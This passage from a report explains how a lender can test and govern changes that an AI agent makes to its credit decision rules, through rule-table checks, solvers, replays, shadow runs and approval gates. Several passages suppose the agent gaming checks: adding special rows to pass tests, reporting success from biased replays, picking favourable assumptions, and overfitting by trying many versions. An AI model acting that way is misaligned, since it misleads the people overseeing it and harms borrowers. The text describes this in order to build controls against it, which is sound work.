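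Checks on data mappings need to compare units as well as types. Annual income and monthly income are both dollar amounts, so a check based on type alone will accept either. If each field has a unit label, software can block a mapping from "dollars per month" to "dollars per year". This fails if the labels are wrong. For example, if an outside supplier starts sending annual figures under a "dollars per month" label, inspecting the lender's own files won't reveal the error.

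Other checks look for overlaps and gaps between the rows of a table. Programmers have used decision tables since the 1960s, but early checking tools required them to sort numbers into bands first. *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables* (Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues, 2016) removed that restriction for tables written in Decision Model and Notation (DMN), a common standard for business rules. Its method treats each row as a shape. If a table has two inputs, such as score and ratio, each row covers a rectangle on a chart. Two rows overlap where their rectangles overlap, and the table has a gap wherever no rectangle covers the chart. The method sweeps a line across the chart, stops wherever a rectangle begins or ends, and records which rectangles the line crosses. For tables with more inputs, it repeats this procedure for each additional column.

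Suppose the agent writes one row that approves applicants with ratios below 38% and another that refuses applicants with ratios above 38%. An applicant at exactly 38% matches neither row, so the outcome depends on the engine's default. The check finds this gap even if no past applicant had that ratio.

Overlaps are harder to judge. Suppose the agent adds a row that refuses ratios above 38% but forgets to delete the old row, which approves scores of at least 640 with ratios up to 43%. The applicant with a score of 655 and a ratio of 41% matches both. If the table allows only one match for each applicant, the check reports an error. But many engines stop at the first matching row, so overlaps are normal in their tables. For these tables, Calvanese and colleagues look for masked rows, which can never take effect because a row with higher priority covers all of their cases. Neither of the two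 rows here masks the other, because each matches some applicants that the other doesn't. The check would therefore find no error, even though the order of the rows determines whether this applicant gets a loan.

The checks are fast enough to run on every proposal. Calvanese and colleagues built nine tables of about 500 to 1,500 rows from 235,629 loans issued through LendingClub, an online lending marketplace, and introduced errors into a tenth of the rows. The slowest check took about 31 seconds on a laptop processor. In one table of 1,492 rows, their method reported 812 groups of overlapping rules. An imitation of an existing commercial editor reported 23,115, more than most reviewers would read, mainly because it listed the same overlaps repeatedly. The tables came from decision trees that predicted each loan's grade, so they resemble a lender's policy only in size and form.

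ACTICO advertises agents that search for gaps and unreachable rules. A lender that buys such a product should probably still run conventional checking software, because that software covers every possible input and gives the same answer each time.

### Well-formed rules with the wrong results

A table can pass all these checks and still decide wrongly. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (Graus, 2026) measured how often this happens when a language model writes the rules. The Dutch government runs a website where people can check whether an activity needs a permit, using decision tables written by experts. Graus gave GPT-5.1 the legal text and a list of the required inputs and outputs, and asked it to write the tables. He then ran 58 of the model's tables and the corresponding official ones on 13,080 combinations of inputs.

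On average the two versions agreed on 51% to 53% of the combinations. When only the best of five attempts was counted for each, 19 of the 58 matched the official version completely and 29 agreed at least 90% of the time. A lender could not count on getting the best attempt, because identifying it would require knowing the correct answers.

Structural similarity to the official rules was a poor guide to whether the model's rules worked. Graus found that the model's rules for wind turbine noise had a structural similarity of 0.85 out of 1 to the official ones, but gave the same results only 30% of the time. The model's rules for alarm systems had two decision steps where the official ones had nine, yet they gave the right answer every time. A reviewer who compared the diagrams would probably have approved the faulty wind turbine rules and questioned the alarm rules, which worked.

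These results likely understate what an agent could do with a lender's rules today. Graus switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, showed it only one example, and gave rare combinations as much weight as common ones. Newer models exist, and changing two numbers is much easier than translating a statute. Giving the model the list of inputs and outputs made its rules 37% to 54% more similar in structure to the official ones, and similarity was lower where the law used long sentences. This suggests that a lender could help its agent by giving it an exact list of fields and results and by writing the credit policy in short sentences.

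The Erste Bank prototype looks more reliable, but Voboril measured something different. The model went through the bank's 90 paragraphs of lending policy five times and extracted 37 distinct rules, of which 33 appeared every time. These included all 16 that an expert considered critical. The model then compared 11 loan files with the rules and marked 11 of the 13 known exceptions to policy. In one of the two misses, it could not tell whether some loan conditions belonged to the new loan or an old one. It also raised false alarms, but an expert reviewed only selected findings, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

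The prototype reads loan files but does not change a decision engine. Its consistency is encouraging, but a model can misread a sentence the same way every time. If the agent at the hypothetical lender always applied the 38% cap to everyone, five runs would agree even if the committee had meant something else.

### Properties that must hold for every applicant

A lender can also write down statements that should be true under any acceptable version of its rules. One is that a higher credit score never turns an approval into a refusal when everything else stays the same. If $A(s,d)$ means that the engine approves an applicant with score $s$ and ratio $d$, the property is

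$$\text{if } A(s,d) \text{ and } s' \ge s, \text{ then } A(s',d)$$

Suppose the agent puts the two caps in the wrong rows. People with scores from 620 to 639 can now have a ratio of up to 43%, while people with scores of 640 or more are limited to 38%. The units are right and the table has no gaps or overlaps, but the engine approves someone with a score of 630 and a ratio of 41% and refuses someone with the same ratio and a score of 655.

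A constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, can find this mistake. For simple comparisons like these, it can also prove that no such values exist. The lender uses it to search for two applicants with the same ratio, where the engine approves the one with the lower score and refuses the other. If the solver finds a pair, the proposal fails, and the pair shows the reviewer what is wrong. Because the solver covers every possible input, an agent cannot pass this check by adding a special row for a known test case.

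Other properties follow the same pattern. A higher debt-to-income ratio should never turn a refusal into an approval. A case with no figure for monthly debts should always go to a person, so that the software never treats the blank as zero. Changing a forbidden field, such as the applicant's sex, should never change the result, although this check does not detect a permitted field that closely tracks the forbidden one. Some lenders will have legitimate exceptions, such as a hardship loan only for people with low scores, so people who know the policy have to choose the properties.

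### The exact difference between two versions

The same kind of solver can compare the old decision logic with the new by searching for an applicant on whom the two versions disagree. Calvanese and colleagues objected that a general solver gives only a yes-or-no answer about a table and does not identify the rows that need repair. This matters less for a comparison, because solvers commonly return an example along with a yes. The lender can then exclude all cases like that example and run the search again, until the solver finds no more disagreements. Chip designers have long used similar methods to confirm that two versions of a circuit behave identically, but there appears to be no published test on a lender's live rules.

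The invented lender's rules are simple enough to compare by hand. The old version approves an applicant if $s \ge 640$ and $d \le 43$, and the new version if $s \ge 620$ and $d \le 38$. People who gain an approval pass both new conditions and fail at least one of the old ones:

$$s \ge 620, \quad d \le 38, \quad \text{and} \quad (s < 640 \ \text{ or } \ d > 43)$$

A ratio cannot be at most 38% and also above 43%, so these people must have failed the old rules on their score. What remains is

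$$620 \le s < 640 \quad \text{and} \quad d \le 38$$

Since scores are whole numbers, the new approvals are the people with scores of 620 to 639 and ratios of at most 38%. People who lose an approval pass both old conditions and fail at least one of the new ones:

$$s \ge 640, \quad d \le 43, \quad \text{and} \quad (s < 620 \ \text{ or } \ d > 38)$$

A score of at least 640 cannot be below 620, so these people must fail on their ratio:

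$$s \ge 640 \quad \text{and} \quad 38 < d \le 43$$

The people newly refused are therefore those with scores of at least 640 and ratios above 38% but no higher than 43%. Everyone outside these two regions gets the same decision as before.

This result would also expose the misunderstanding about the committee's sentence. Both readings have correct units, leave no gaps and never penalise a higher score, so the earlier checks cannot distinguish them. But if the committee wanted the tighter ratio only for newly accepted applicants, there should be no new refusals, and the comparison shows a whole region of them under the other reading. A committee member can see which reading is wrong without any knowledge of code.

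With only two inputs, the lender could try every case instead of using a solver. If scores run from 300 to 850 and the engine rounds ratios to whole percentages from 0 to 100, there are 55,651 combinations, and a computer can quickly run them all through both versions. The versions disagree on 1,835 of them, with 780 new approvals and 1,055 new refusals. These figures count combinations rather than people, and some combinations may have no applicants while others have hundreds.

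Trying every case runs the engine itself, whereas a solver works on a translation of the engine's rules into logic, and the translation can be wrong. Suppose the real engine rounds a ratio of 38.4% down to 38% before comparing it with the cap. If the translation omits the rounding, the solver will report a new refusal for someone whom the engine would still approve. The system in *Confidently Wrong* largely avoids this problem because its solver's constraints are also the rules that decide each applicant's case. Most lenders would have to build the translation separately and test it against their engine.

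### Sound policy, missing properties and learned models

None of these checks can determine whether the intended policy is a good one. The invented lender's proposal has valid units, a complete table and sensible properties, and the comparison describes its effect exactly. The lender still needs data on past loans to predict whether people with scores of 620 to 639 will repay, and it must use judgement to decide whether it should refuse people with scores above 640 to make room for them.

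The list of properties may also be incomplete. An engine that refuses everyone satisfies the rule that a higher score never turns an approval into a refusal, so the mistaken cap of 0.38 would pass that check. The lender would need another property, for example that certain typical applicants must be approved. It can look for missing properties by planting errors, such as swapped caps or a wrong unit, and counting how many the checks catch. This improves the list but cannot complete it, because people can only plant errors they have thought of.

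Scoring models pose a different problem, because a model trained on past loans may have no short list of rules to compare. The model in *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026), trained on about 1.1 million LendingClub loans, uses 18 inputs. If each input could take only ten values, there would be $10^{18}$ combinations, and a computer testing a million per second would need about 32,000 years to try them all. A solver does not have to try every combination, and this type of model consists of decision trees, which are sets of rules. But the trees interact, and the solver's work can grow very quickly with their number, so comparing two large models exactly is often infeasible.

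A lender can still obtain partial assurance. Some training software can prevent a model's predicted risk from rising when a chosen input improves, which guarantees one property without a search. Comparing the scores of many sampled applicants gives evidence about people who resemble them, though the sample may omit rare combinations of inputs. The lender can also use exact checks on everything that happens after the model produces a score. For instance, the derivation of the two changed regions holds however the lender calculates its scores.

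But the derivation assumes that an applicant's score stays the same. Suppose an agent refits the scoring model and leaves both cut-offs alone. A solver that compares the rule tables will correctly report no difference, but the applicant who scored 655 now scores 615 and is refused. To find such applicants, the lender has to run real applications through the old and new models.

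## Comparing the old and new decision logic on real applications

The invented lender can work out from its rules which scores and ratios will get a different decision, but not how many applicants have them. To count them, it has to run actual applications through both versions. It can use past applications (a replay), use live ones while only the old logic decides (a shadow run), or let the new logic decide for a small share of applicants (a limited live release).

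| | Replay | Shadow run | Limited live release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | stored, from past months | live, as they arrive | live, split at random |
| Held fixed | the stored inputs | one shared copy of the inputs | the mix of applicants, on average |
| Compared | decisions, prices and reasons | the same, plus speed and failures | the same, plus repayment |
| Which logic decides | neither | old | new, for a small share |

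### Replaying a month of applications

The lender first reruns the old logic on the stored inputs from last month's 10,000 applications and checks that the results match its original decisions. If 40 results differ, something besides the agent's edit has changed, perhaps a shared function, and the lender needs to find the cause before it continues. It then runs the same inputs through the new logic, keeps everything else the same, and lists every applicant whose decision, price or refusal reason is different.

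The replay works only if it uses the same inputs the engine originally used. Suppose the lender kept its decisions but threw away the credit bureau files, so it requests new ones for the replay. The applicant with a ratio of 41% got her loan, and her new file includes its $100 monthly payment. This raises her monthly debt payments from $1,640 to $1,740 and her ratio to 43.5%, so the old logic now refuses her even though it originally approved her. New files also include payments that people missed after they applied. If the lender tests a rule on these files, the rule will look better at spotting risky borrowers than it can be in use.

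Dates cause a similar problem. Suppose someone applied in January, 20 months after missing a payment, and the lender replays her application in October. If the engine measures from the date of the replay, the missed payment is 29 months old, and an attribute that covers the past two years no longer counts it. The lender therefore has to set the engine's clock to the date of each application. Equifax's software had the opposite fault, using a fixed date where it needed the current one.

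Lenders may also record different things for applicants they accept and those they refuse. *Hidden Tails* (2026) documents this in LendingClub's public files. For issued loans, the amount on file can reflect a reduction by the credit department, while for refused applications it is the full amount requested. The files give a credit score range for issued loans but a single score for refusals. Some fields, such as the interest rate, exist only for accepted applicants. An agent that designs a rule with these fields could find a strong pattern that reflects only LendingClub's record-keeping.

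The invented lender's records could also have a gap. If its engine checks the credit score first and stops at a failure, it never calculates a debt-to-income ratio for anyone with a score below 640. The replay then lacks the ratio for the people whom the new rules might approve. The lender can calculate the ratio afterwards if it stored the applicants' debts and income. Otherwise it has to wait for live applications.

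### Running the new logic in shadow

In a shadow run, the old engine gathers the bureau file and other data for each application as usual. The new logic receives a copy of these inputs and writes its result to a separate log. The applicant receives only the old engine's decision. Lenders can buy software for this. LendingMetrics' *technology led testing is crucial for modern credit policies* describes a replay module and "passive engines" that run beside the active one, and DigiFi's *Product Update* describes a similar shadow test.

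A shadow run covers things that a replay can miss, such as a field that a data supplier added last week or a calculation that takes too long under heavy load. The old engine should not wait for the new one, so that a slow or broken shadow run cannot delay real decisions.

The new logic must not request its own bureau file. Bureaus record enquiries that lenders make for credit applications, and scoring models can treat several enquiries as a sign of risk. If each version requests a file, one application leaves two enquiries, and the test may lower the applicant's score. The lender also pays for the file twice. If the bureau updates its data between the two requests, the versions may produce different decisions even though their rules would treat the same file identically.

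Shadow code can also affect customers by accident, because it is often a full copy of the engine, including the parts that carry out decisions. It might send a refusal letter to someone the old engine has just approved, or reserve money for a loan that nobody has granted. It might also write its refusal into the lender's customer records, which is harder to notice. If another rule rejects anyone the lender refused in the past 30 days and the applicant applies again in that time, the new application will fail because of a decision that never took effect.

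To prevent this, the lender can run the shadow without the passwords for email, payments, customer records and the credit bureau, and let it write only to its log. The agent should have no way to add those passwords. Before real applications arrive, staff can send an invented applicant through the system and confirm that it sends no letter and makes no enquiry.

Replays and shadow runs can find only differences between the versions, so they miss any mistake that both versions share. Comparing two versions that used the same formula would not have revealed Wells Fargo's inflated attorneys' fees, however many borrowers the bank included.

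No lender appears to have published results from a shadow run. The nearest practical account is from Burning Cost (2026), a blog on insurance modelling, which describes a software library that runs a new pricing model in shadow by default, in one example on 10% of policies. A user must deliberately suppress a warning to let the new model set real prices. Shadow mode is a sensible default for lending too, although a lender that already has the inputs can usually run the shadow on every application.

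### The swap set

Suppose the invented lender replays its month of 10,000 applications and gets these results. For simplicity, neither version refers anyone to a person.

| | New logic approves | New logic refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old logic approves** | 5,500 | 500 | 6,000 |
| **Old logic refuses** | 700 | 3,300 | 4,000 |
| **Total** | 6,200 | 3,800 | 10,000 |

The approval rate rises from 60% to 62%, but 1,200 people, or 12% of applicants, get a different decision. These people are the swap set. A manager who looks only at the approval rate would miss most of the change, because the 500 new refusals offset most of the 700 new approvals. If the two groups were the same size, the rate would not change.

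The lender should compare the swap set with the regions it derived from the rules. All 700 new approvals should fall in one region and all 500 new refusals in the other. Even one changed decision outside its expected region is a warning. For example, if someone with a score of 700 and a ratio of 30% is newly refused, the two numbers in the rule table cannot be the reason. The agent has probably altered something else, or the engine doesn't work as the lender believed.

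Staff can then read a sample of cases from each group and break the counts down by product, region, sales channel and, where the law permits, protected group. If the committee did not intend any new refusals, it can see that the mistake affects 500 people a month.

Lenders have used swap sets for years to judge new scoring models. Experian's *Updating Your Decisioning or Scoring System?* (2018) describes the aim as swapping out bad accounts and swapping in good ones. It lists three possible goals: more approvals at the same default rate, fewer defaults at the same approval rate, or more active customers with both rates unchanged. The manager at the invented lender asked for more approvals at the same default rate. The counts in the table show that approvals will rise, but not that the 700 people swapped in are good accounts.

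### The applicants with no repayment history

Suppose 3% of the 5,500 people whom both versions approve will default, along with 4% of the 500 whom only the old version approves. Under the old logic the lender has 165 + 20 = 185 defaults among 6,000 loans, a rate of 3.08%. If the 700 new borrowers default at a rate $r$, the new logic does no worse only if

$$\frac{165 + 700r}{6{,}200} \le \frac{185}{6{,}000}$$

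which gives $r \le 3.74\%$. At most 26 of the 700 can default. This is a demanding limit, since it is lower than the 4% rate of the people whom the lender would stop accepting. The new borrowers have weaker credit scores than those people but also less debt for their income, so it isn't obvious whether they would meet it.

The lender cannot look up whether most of the 700 applicants would have repaid, because it refused them. A few might have had an earlier loan, and others might have got one because an employee made an exception. But employees usually have a reason for making an exception, so those applicants may be safer than the rest.

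An agent could still easily report success if it tests the new rules only on past loans. The new rules would approve 5,500 of those loans, which have a default rate of 3.00%, compared with 3.08% under the old rules. The rate falls only because the new rules reject 500 riskier borrowers and the test leaves out the 700 new ones. LendingMetrics makes a similar mistake when it promises that a lender thinking of approving more applicants with slightly weak credit can replay 10,000 old applications and "see precisely how default rates" would have shifted. The replay contains no defaults or repayments for applicants the lender refused.

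Lenders can be far too optimistic if they judge all applicants by the ones they accepted. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses unusually good data on this from Monedo, an online lender where some of the researchers worked. Monedo had approved 1,967 applicants in Spain at random, including people it would normally refuse. In this random group, 66% fell behind by at least three months in a row, compared with 39% of the customers accepted in the normal way. The default rate of the 700 applicants here is probably closer to that of existing borrowers, because Monedo's small loans were very risky and its random sample covered all kinds of applicants, whereas the 700 are all close to the old cut-off. But the lender needs to know their default rate to within a fraction of a percentage point.

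### Estimating how refused applicants would have repaid

Reject inference is a group of methods for estimating how refused applicants would have repaid. The simplest fits a model to the accepted applicants and applies it to the refused ones. This assumes that a refused applicant would have repaid as reliably as an accepted applicant with the same recorded details.

The assumption is fairly safe if the engine makes every decision from recorded data. It fails when staff overrule the engine because of something not in the data. In an example that Kozodoi and colleagues take from earlier research, a lender refuses people with a court judgment for debt even if their scores are good. The people it accepts with those scores have no such judgments, so they repay better than the refused applicants would have.

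Even if the assumption holds, the method needs accepted people who resemble the refused ones. The invented lender has none, because it refused everyone with a score below 640. LendingClub's data have the same gap. In 2012, about 46% of the applications had scores below 660, and *Hidden Tails* found that LendingClub had issued no loans for them. A model can still make a prediction for someone with a score of 630, but it does so by extending a pattern from people with higher scores.

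Analysts can add a margin for this uncertainty through a method called parcelling. They divide refused applicants into score bands and assign each band a default rate, often higher than the rate for accepted people in the same band. The invented lender would have to use a rate from the next band up. Suppose borrowers with scores from 640 to 659 and ratios of at most 38% default at a rate of 3.2%. If the analyst assumes that the 700 are 10% riskier, their rate is 3.5% and the plan passes, but at 20% riskier the rate is 3.8% and the plan fails. Nobody can tell from the lender's records which assumption is right. An agent that has to raise approvals could choose the lower figure and give a plausible reason for it.

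Reweighting counts some accepted applicants more heavily because they resemble people whom the lender usually refused. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) shows how fragile this can be, using 9,780 applications to a German bank that had accepted 4,000 of them. The bank accepted only 6.5% of new customers, so those few had to represent the many it refused. In the most extreme case, one accepted applicant stood for about 307 applications. After weighting, the 4,000 loans carried about as much information as 342 equally weighted loans.

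More ambitious methods try to correct for what the lender knew but did not record. They need a shadow variable (unrelated to shadow runs), which is a characteristic that predicts repayment but had no separate influence on the decision to lend. A 2013 study of the same German data, which Bücker co-authored, used the number of months that applicants had lived at their current address. His new analysis finds that this barely predicted repayment. The earlier study's estimate implied that the odds of acceptance were 939 times higher for good borrowers than for bad ones. Bücker's recalculated range runs from about 1.6 times to more than 600,000 times, but he cautions that he has not established how reliable the range is.

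Bücker argues that this difficulty is inherent in lending. Lenders base their decisions on characteristics that predict repayment, so any characteristic useful enough for the correction has usually influenced the decision already. He found no suitable characteristic in the German data or in 1.8 million LendingClub applications from 2014. This seems a strong objection to any claim that a reject inference method can recover the missing information from the lender's own files.

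Kozodoi and colleagues could test the methods directly because they knew whether Monedo's randomly approved borrowers had repaid. Only four of the nine corrections they tested ranked better overall than ignoring the refused applicants. Labelling every refused applicant as a defaulter did worst. Their own method, which adds estimated outcomes for a selected subset of the refused applicants, did best. It lowered the bad-loan rate among the safest-looking 20% to 40% of applicants from 23.9% to 22.1%. The gain is modest, and it comes from a single lender and from researchers testing their own method.

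They gained more from using refused applicants to evaluate a model than to train it. Their evaluation method gives each refused applicant a probability of default, usually from the current score, draws random outcomes from those probabilities many times, and averages the results. On Monedo's data, the method's typical error in predicting the bad-loan rate among approved applicants was 1.3 percentage points, compared with 3.6 when they ignored refused applicants. The invented lender has much lower default rates, so the error there would probably be smaller, but the lender has to tell 3.7% from 4%. Giving its committee the limit of 3.7% and a range of estimates would be more honest than presenting one inferred default rate as a finding.

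### Letting the new logic decide for a few

A limited live release, which lenders call champion-challenger testing, can provide the missing repayment data. FICO's *Adaptive Control* defines the champion as the lender's current approach and a challenger as an alternative that differs from it in a specified way. The lender sends a small share of applicants to the challenger and acts on its decisions.

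The lender has to assign applicants to the old or new logic at random, or the two groups will differ for reasons unrelated to the rules. Each person's assignment should also stay the same. Burning Cost's software uses a hash, a calculation that turns an identifier into a number that looks random but is always the same for that identifier. A lender could send everyone in the lowest tenth of these numbers to the new logic. It should calculate the hash from the person's identity, because a hash of the application number would give a refused applicant a new number each time she applied. The lender must also store which version handled each person, because, as FICO points out, no comparison is possible without that record.

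With a 10% share, the new logic decides about 1,000 of the invented lender's applications each month. It approves about 70 applicants whom the old logic would have refused, and refuses about 50 whom the old logic would have approved. The lender runs the test because it will eventually show how the 70 repay. In a shadow run, the 50 would have received loans. The lender can learn how people like them repay only from the other 90% of applicants, because the old logic still approves such people there.

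A live release also shows how people respond to a rule. If the maximum ratio drops to 38%, a broker may suggest a smaller loan or leave out a debt to keep a client under the limit. A replay cannot show this because it uses applications submitted under the old limit.

The most informative test of the 700 would be to approve some of them at random and change nothing else. Lenders have done this with people they would normally refuse. The economists Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman ran an experiment in South Africa with 787 applicants whom a lender had rejected under its normal criteria but considered potentially creditworthy. Anyone a loan officer found "egregiously uncreditworthy" was ineligible, according to Innovations for Poverty Action. J-PAL's *Small Individual Loans and Mental Health in South Africa* reports that the loans to these marginal applicants were profitable, but much less so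 than loans to more creditworthy people.

*Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which a Nigerian digital lender approved half of 46,937 new applicants regardless of their credit score. The lender kept its fraud checks on, and its first loans averaged about $15. After roughly three months, the approved applicants reported better well-being, and the researchers found no large harm to their finances. But 23% of borrowers in the survey sample defaulted at least once, and the lender barred defaulters from future loans. The results provide little evidence about what would happen to someone who could not repay a loan of several thousand dollars. An engineering error also delayed the assignment of some applicants, and the researchers had to adjust their analysis for it, so the software that splits applicants needs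 testing too.

*Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) compares two ways to choose which refused applicants to approve in such tests. A lender can give them all the same chance or vary the chance with the predicted result. Equal chances are simpler, and varying them could give applicants a reason to make their applications look worse if a worse prediction raised their odds of selection. Either way, the lender knowingly lends to some people who are likely to default, and default harms them as well as the lender. It seems reasonable for the invented lender to start with small loans to applicants close to the old cut-off.

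Live tests also need legal advice before they begin. Burning Cost recommends legal approval before a new insurance model sets real prices, partly because of the UK's Consumer Duty, which requires financial firms to aim for good outcomes for customers.

### A car lender's test on two million applications

The largest published champion-challenger test in lending compared an automated system with human underwriters. A top-ten American car lender introduced the system in 2013 and randomly assigned each application to it or to the underwriters, with equal probability. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, analysed about 2 million applications from 4,000 car dealerships. These applications led to about 140,000 loans.

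The automated system's loans earned 10.2% more profit (2.7 percentage points) and had a 6.8% lower default rate (1.6 percentage points). Jansen and colleagues reported the same figures in the version they published in 2025. The system also charged about 0.44 percentage points more interest, so choosing better borrowers probably explains only part of the extra profit. Some loans were still running when the data ended, so Jansen and colleagues estimated their future defaults and payments from older loans.

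The random split makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison of the years before and after the system was introduced. But it compares software with human judgement, so it is weak evidence about whether one version of the software is better than another.

Its most useful lesson for the invented lender is that a difference in defaults can take two years to show clearly. The car lender restricted risky loans worth more than 125% of the car's value, and human underwriters favoured risky borrowers just below that limit. For loans in this range, the software's estimated advantage in defaults was 0.4 percentage points after 12 months, 1.6 after 18, 4.3 after 24 and 8 after 36. The researchers could not distinguish the first two estimates from chance. A lender that ended the test after a year would have concluded that the two methods performed equally well on these loans.

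### How many applications are enough

Software defects usually appear sooner than defaults, but a rare one may not occur at all in a short test. Suppose a defect affects a share $f$ of applications. The probability that it is absent from $n$ randomly chosen applications is $(1-f)^n$. To have a 95% chance of including at least one case, the lender needs

$$(1-f)^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)} \approx \frac{3}{f}$$

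The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and, for a small $f$, $\ln(1-f)$ is about $-f$. Finding a defect that affects 1 applicant in 2,000 therefore takes about 6,000 applications. With 330 applications a day, a shadow run on all of them takes 18 days. A live release to 10% of applicants takes about six months. If the lender missed this defect, it would affect about 60 people a year.

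By the same rule, a lender that examines 6,000 applications and finds no defect can be 95% confident that any remaining defect affects fewer than 1 in 2,000 applications. Replaying a full year's 120,000 applications without finding a defect lowers that limit to 1 in 40,000. Replays are therefore the easiest way to look for rare problems, provided that the older inputs are complete.

These calculations assume that cases occur independently and that someone recognises them. An 18-day run may miss a defect that appears only on the last day of a quarter, however many people apply. A wrong refusal with a plausible reason is easy to overlook among 1,200 changed decisions. Software can flag any applicant outside the expected regions, but a person may have to find the mistakes inside them.

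Measuring the default rate takes much longer. At 70 a month, the live release needs ten months to produce 700 new borrowers, and then the lender has to wait for them to repay or default. Suppose 26 of them default, which is just within the limit. That result would be consistent with a true default rate anywhere from about 2.5% to 5.4%. Even after a test that lasts two or three years, the lender could not be sure that the new rules meet the manager's goal. It could enlarge the test, but that would expose more people to rules that might be wrong.

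### Watching for drift

Because defaults arrive so late, lenders also watch whether their applicants are changing. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes the measures they use as a way to validate scoring models, to some extent, before outcomes are available. The most familiar is the population stability index (PSI). An analyst divides the scores into bands and compares the share of applicants in each band now, $q_i$, with the share in an earlier period, $p_i$:

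$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The index is zero if nothing has changed. Suppose the low, middle and high bands used to hold 20%, 50% and 30% of applicants, and now hold 25%, 50% and 25%. The low band contributes $0.05 \times \ln 1.25$, or about 0.011, the high band about 0.009, and the middle band nothing. The total is about 0.02. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 are unimportant and values above 0.25 need investigation.

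The index is good at catching gross errors in the data. If an income field switched from monthly to annual amounts, almost every debt-to-income ratio would fall into the lowest band and the index would be very large. It is much worse at catching a defect that affects 1 applicant in 2,000, because that barely changes the share of applicants in each band.

The index can also raise false alarms. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that one small band can dominate the total. For example, a band that grows from 0.1% of applicants to 2% contributes 0.057, nearly three times as much as the whole shift in the previous example. The paper also proposes replacing fixed thresholds with a statistical test, since the meaning of a given value can depend on the sample size. With ten bands and a large earlier sample, chance alone gives an average index of roughly $9/n$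 for $n$ new applicants. The 10% release handles 33 applicants a day, so its daily index would average about 0.27, above the usual alarm level, even if nothing had changed. Over a month of 1,000 applicants, the average would be 0.009.

A stable index does not guarantee that loans will perform as before. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* gives the example of a debt collection model whose inputs can look steady while inflation or higher interest rates reduce people's ability to pay. The index also cannot be used to distinguish a real change in applicants from an unstable input. In a live release, the lender can partly separate these two causes by comparing the two randomly chosen groups with each other. Both groups face the same economy, so a large difference in their applicants points to a fault in the assignment or the data.

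### Stop conditions

Before the release, the lender should decide what would make it stop. The invented lender might stop if even one decision changes outside the two expected regions, because the rules allow none. It might also stop if the approval rate strays too far from the 62% expected from the replay. After a week, the new logic will have handled about 230 people, and chance could easily move the rate by several points. A range of 52% to 72% would rarely trigger a false alarm but would quickly catch a wrong unit in the cap. After a month, the lender can narrow the range to between 57% and 67%.

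Repayment needs its own condition for returning to the old logic, based on early signs such as missed first payments. Suppose the lender expects 3.7% of the new borrowers to miss their first payment. In a month with 70 new borrowers, that is two or three people, and eight or more would occur by chance less than once in 200 months. If eight or more miss it, the lender sends all new applicants back to the old logic while staff investigate.

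Choosing these limits afterwards would make them much less useful, because a manager who wants the change to succeed can find a reason to excuse eight missed payments, such as a holiday or a problem at the payment company. Frequent checking makes false alarms more likely. If a weekly test has a 5% chance of one, and each week is independent, the chance of at least one in 12 weeks is 46%. The lender therefore has to fix the number of checks along with the limits, and require stronger evidence for an alarm if it checks often. The agent must not be able to edit the limits or the number of checks.

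The lender also needs conditions for expanding the release. Otherwise, after a few weeks without problems, it may apply the new logic to every applicant before any of the new borrowers has had time to default.

### An agent that sees the results repeatedly

An agent can produce a new proposal in minutes, run it through the replay, look at the result and try again. If it keeps whichever proposal scores best, then after enough attempts it may find rules that suit last month's applicants by coincidence, even if it never cheats.

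Suppose the lender's 6,000 approved borrowers live in 100 areas, with 60 in each, and the true default rate is 3% everywhere. The probability that an area has no defaults is $0.97^{60}$, or about 16%, so about 16 areas would have none by chance. An agent looking for areas where the rules could be relaxed would find these, and the replay would show no defaults there. The next borrowers from those areas would still default at 3%. A rule based on where people live may also discriminate unlawfully.

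Human analysts make the same mistake, called overfitting, but they rarely have time to try a thousand versions. Quirini and colleagues propose a feedback loop for adjusting thresholds, which would have this problem if the new thresholds were tested on the same cases used to choose them. They report no test of such a loop on new cases.

The usual protection is to divide the past applications before the agent starts. The agent can study one part without limit, while the lender keeps the rest where the agent cannot read it and uses it once, on the final proposal. If the proposal fails and the agent learns why, those applications are no longer a fair test. Even a pass or fail result gives the agent some information, and after a hundred attempts it could find a version that passes by luck. The lender should limit the number of attempts and record them all, including failures.

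The lender can use each month's new applications as a fresh test. It can freeze the proposal, run it in shadow on people who had not yet applied when the agent finished, and check whether the swap set has the size and makeup that the replay predicted. If the agent edits the proposal during the run, the lender has to restart the count of applications at zero.

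## Approval gates and human review

After a proposal passes its tests and a shadow run, someone must still decide whether it goes live. Lenders can organise this decision as a series of approval gates. A change passes a gate only when it meets named conditions and an authorised person or check accepts it. The invented lender's proposal, which lowers the minimum score to 620 and the maximum ratio to 38%, might go through four gates.

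### One change at four gates

The credit policy owner, who is responsible for the lender's written lending rules, decides whether the lender wants this policy. She receives the committee's original sentence, the two altered values, and the swap set of 700 new approvals and 500 new refusals. If the committee meant the 38% cap only for people with scores from 620 to 639, she rejects the proposal. If the committee meant it for everyone and accepts the 500 refusals, she approves it.

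The proposal then goes to a validator who had no part in designing it. He receives the replay, the results on applications that the agent never saw, and a log of every version the agent tried. He checks whether the evidence shows that approvals will rise without more defaults. For that to happen, the new borrowers would have to default at a rate of at most 3.74%, and the lender has almost no repayment data on such borrowers. He therefore rejects a full release but accepts a release to 10% of applicants. He would reject even the limited release if the agent had seen the applications set aside for the final test.

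A validator needs to see individual decisions as well as overall scores, because similar scores can hide changed decisions. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) demonstrates this with an ordinary statistical model. Han fitted the model to 5,808 home-equity credit records, then refitted it to 7,745 without changing the code or thresholds. On 1,937 other records, the two versions separated good and bad borrowers almost equally well, scoring 0.7901 and 0.7899 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but 23 decisions changed. One applicant's estimated risk fell from 0.558 to 0.549, below the 0.55 threshold, which changed a refusal to a referral.

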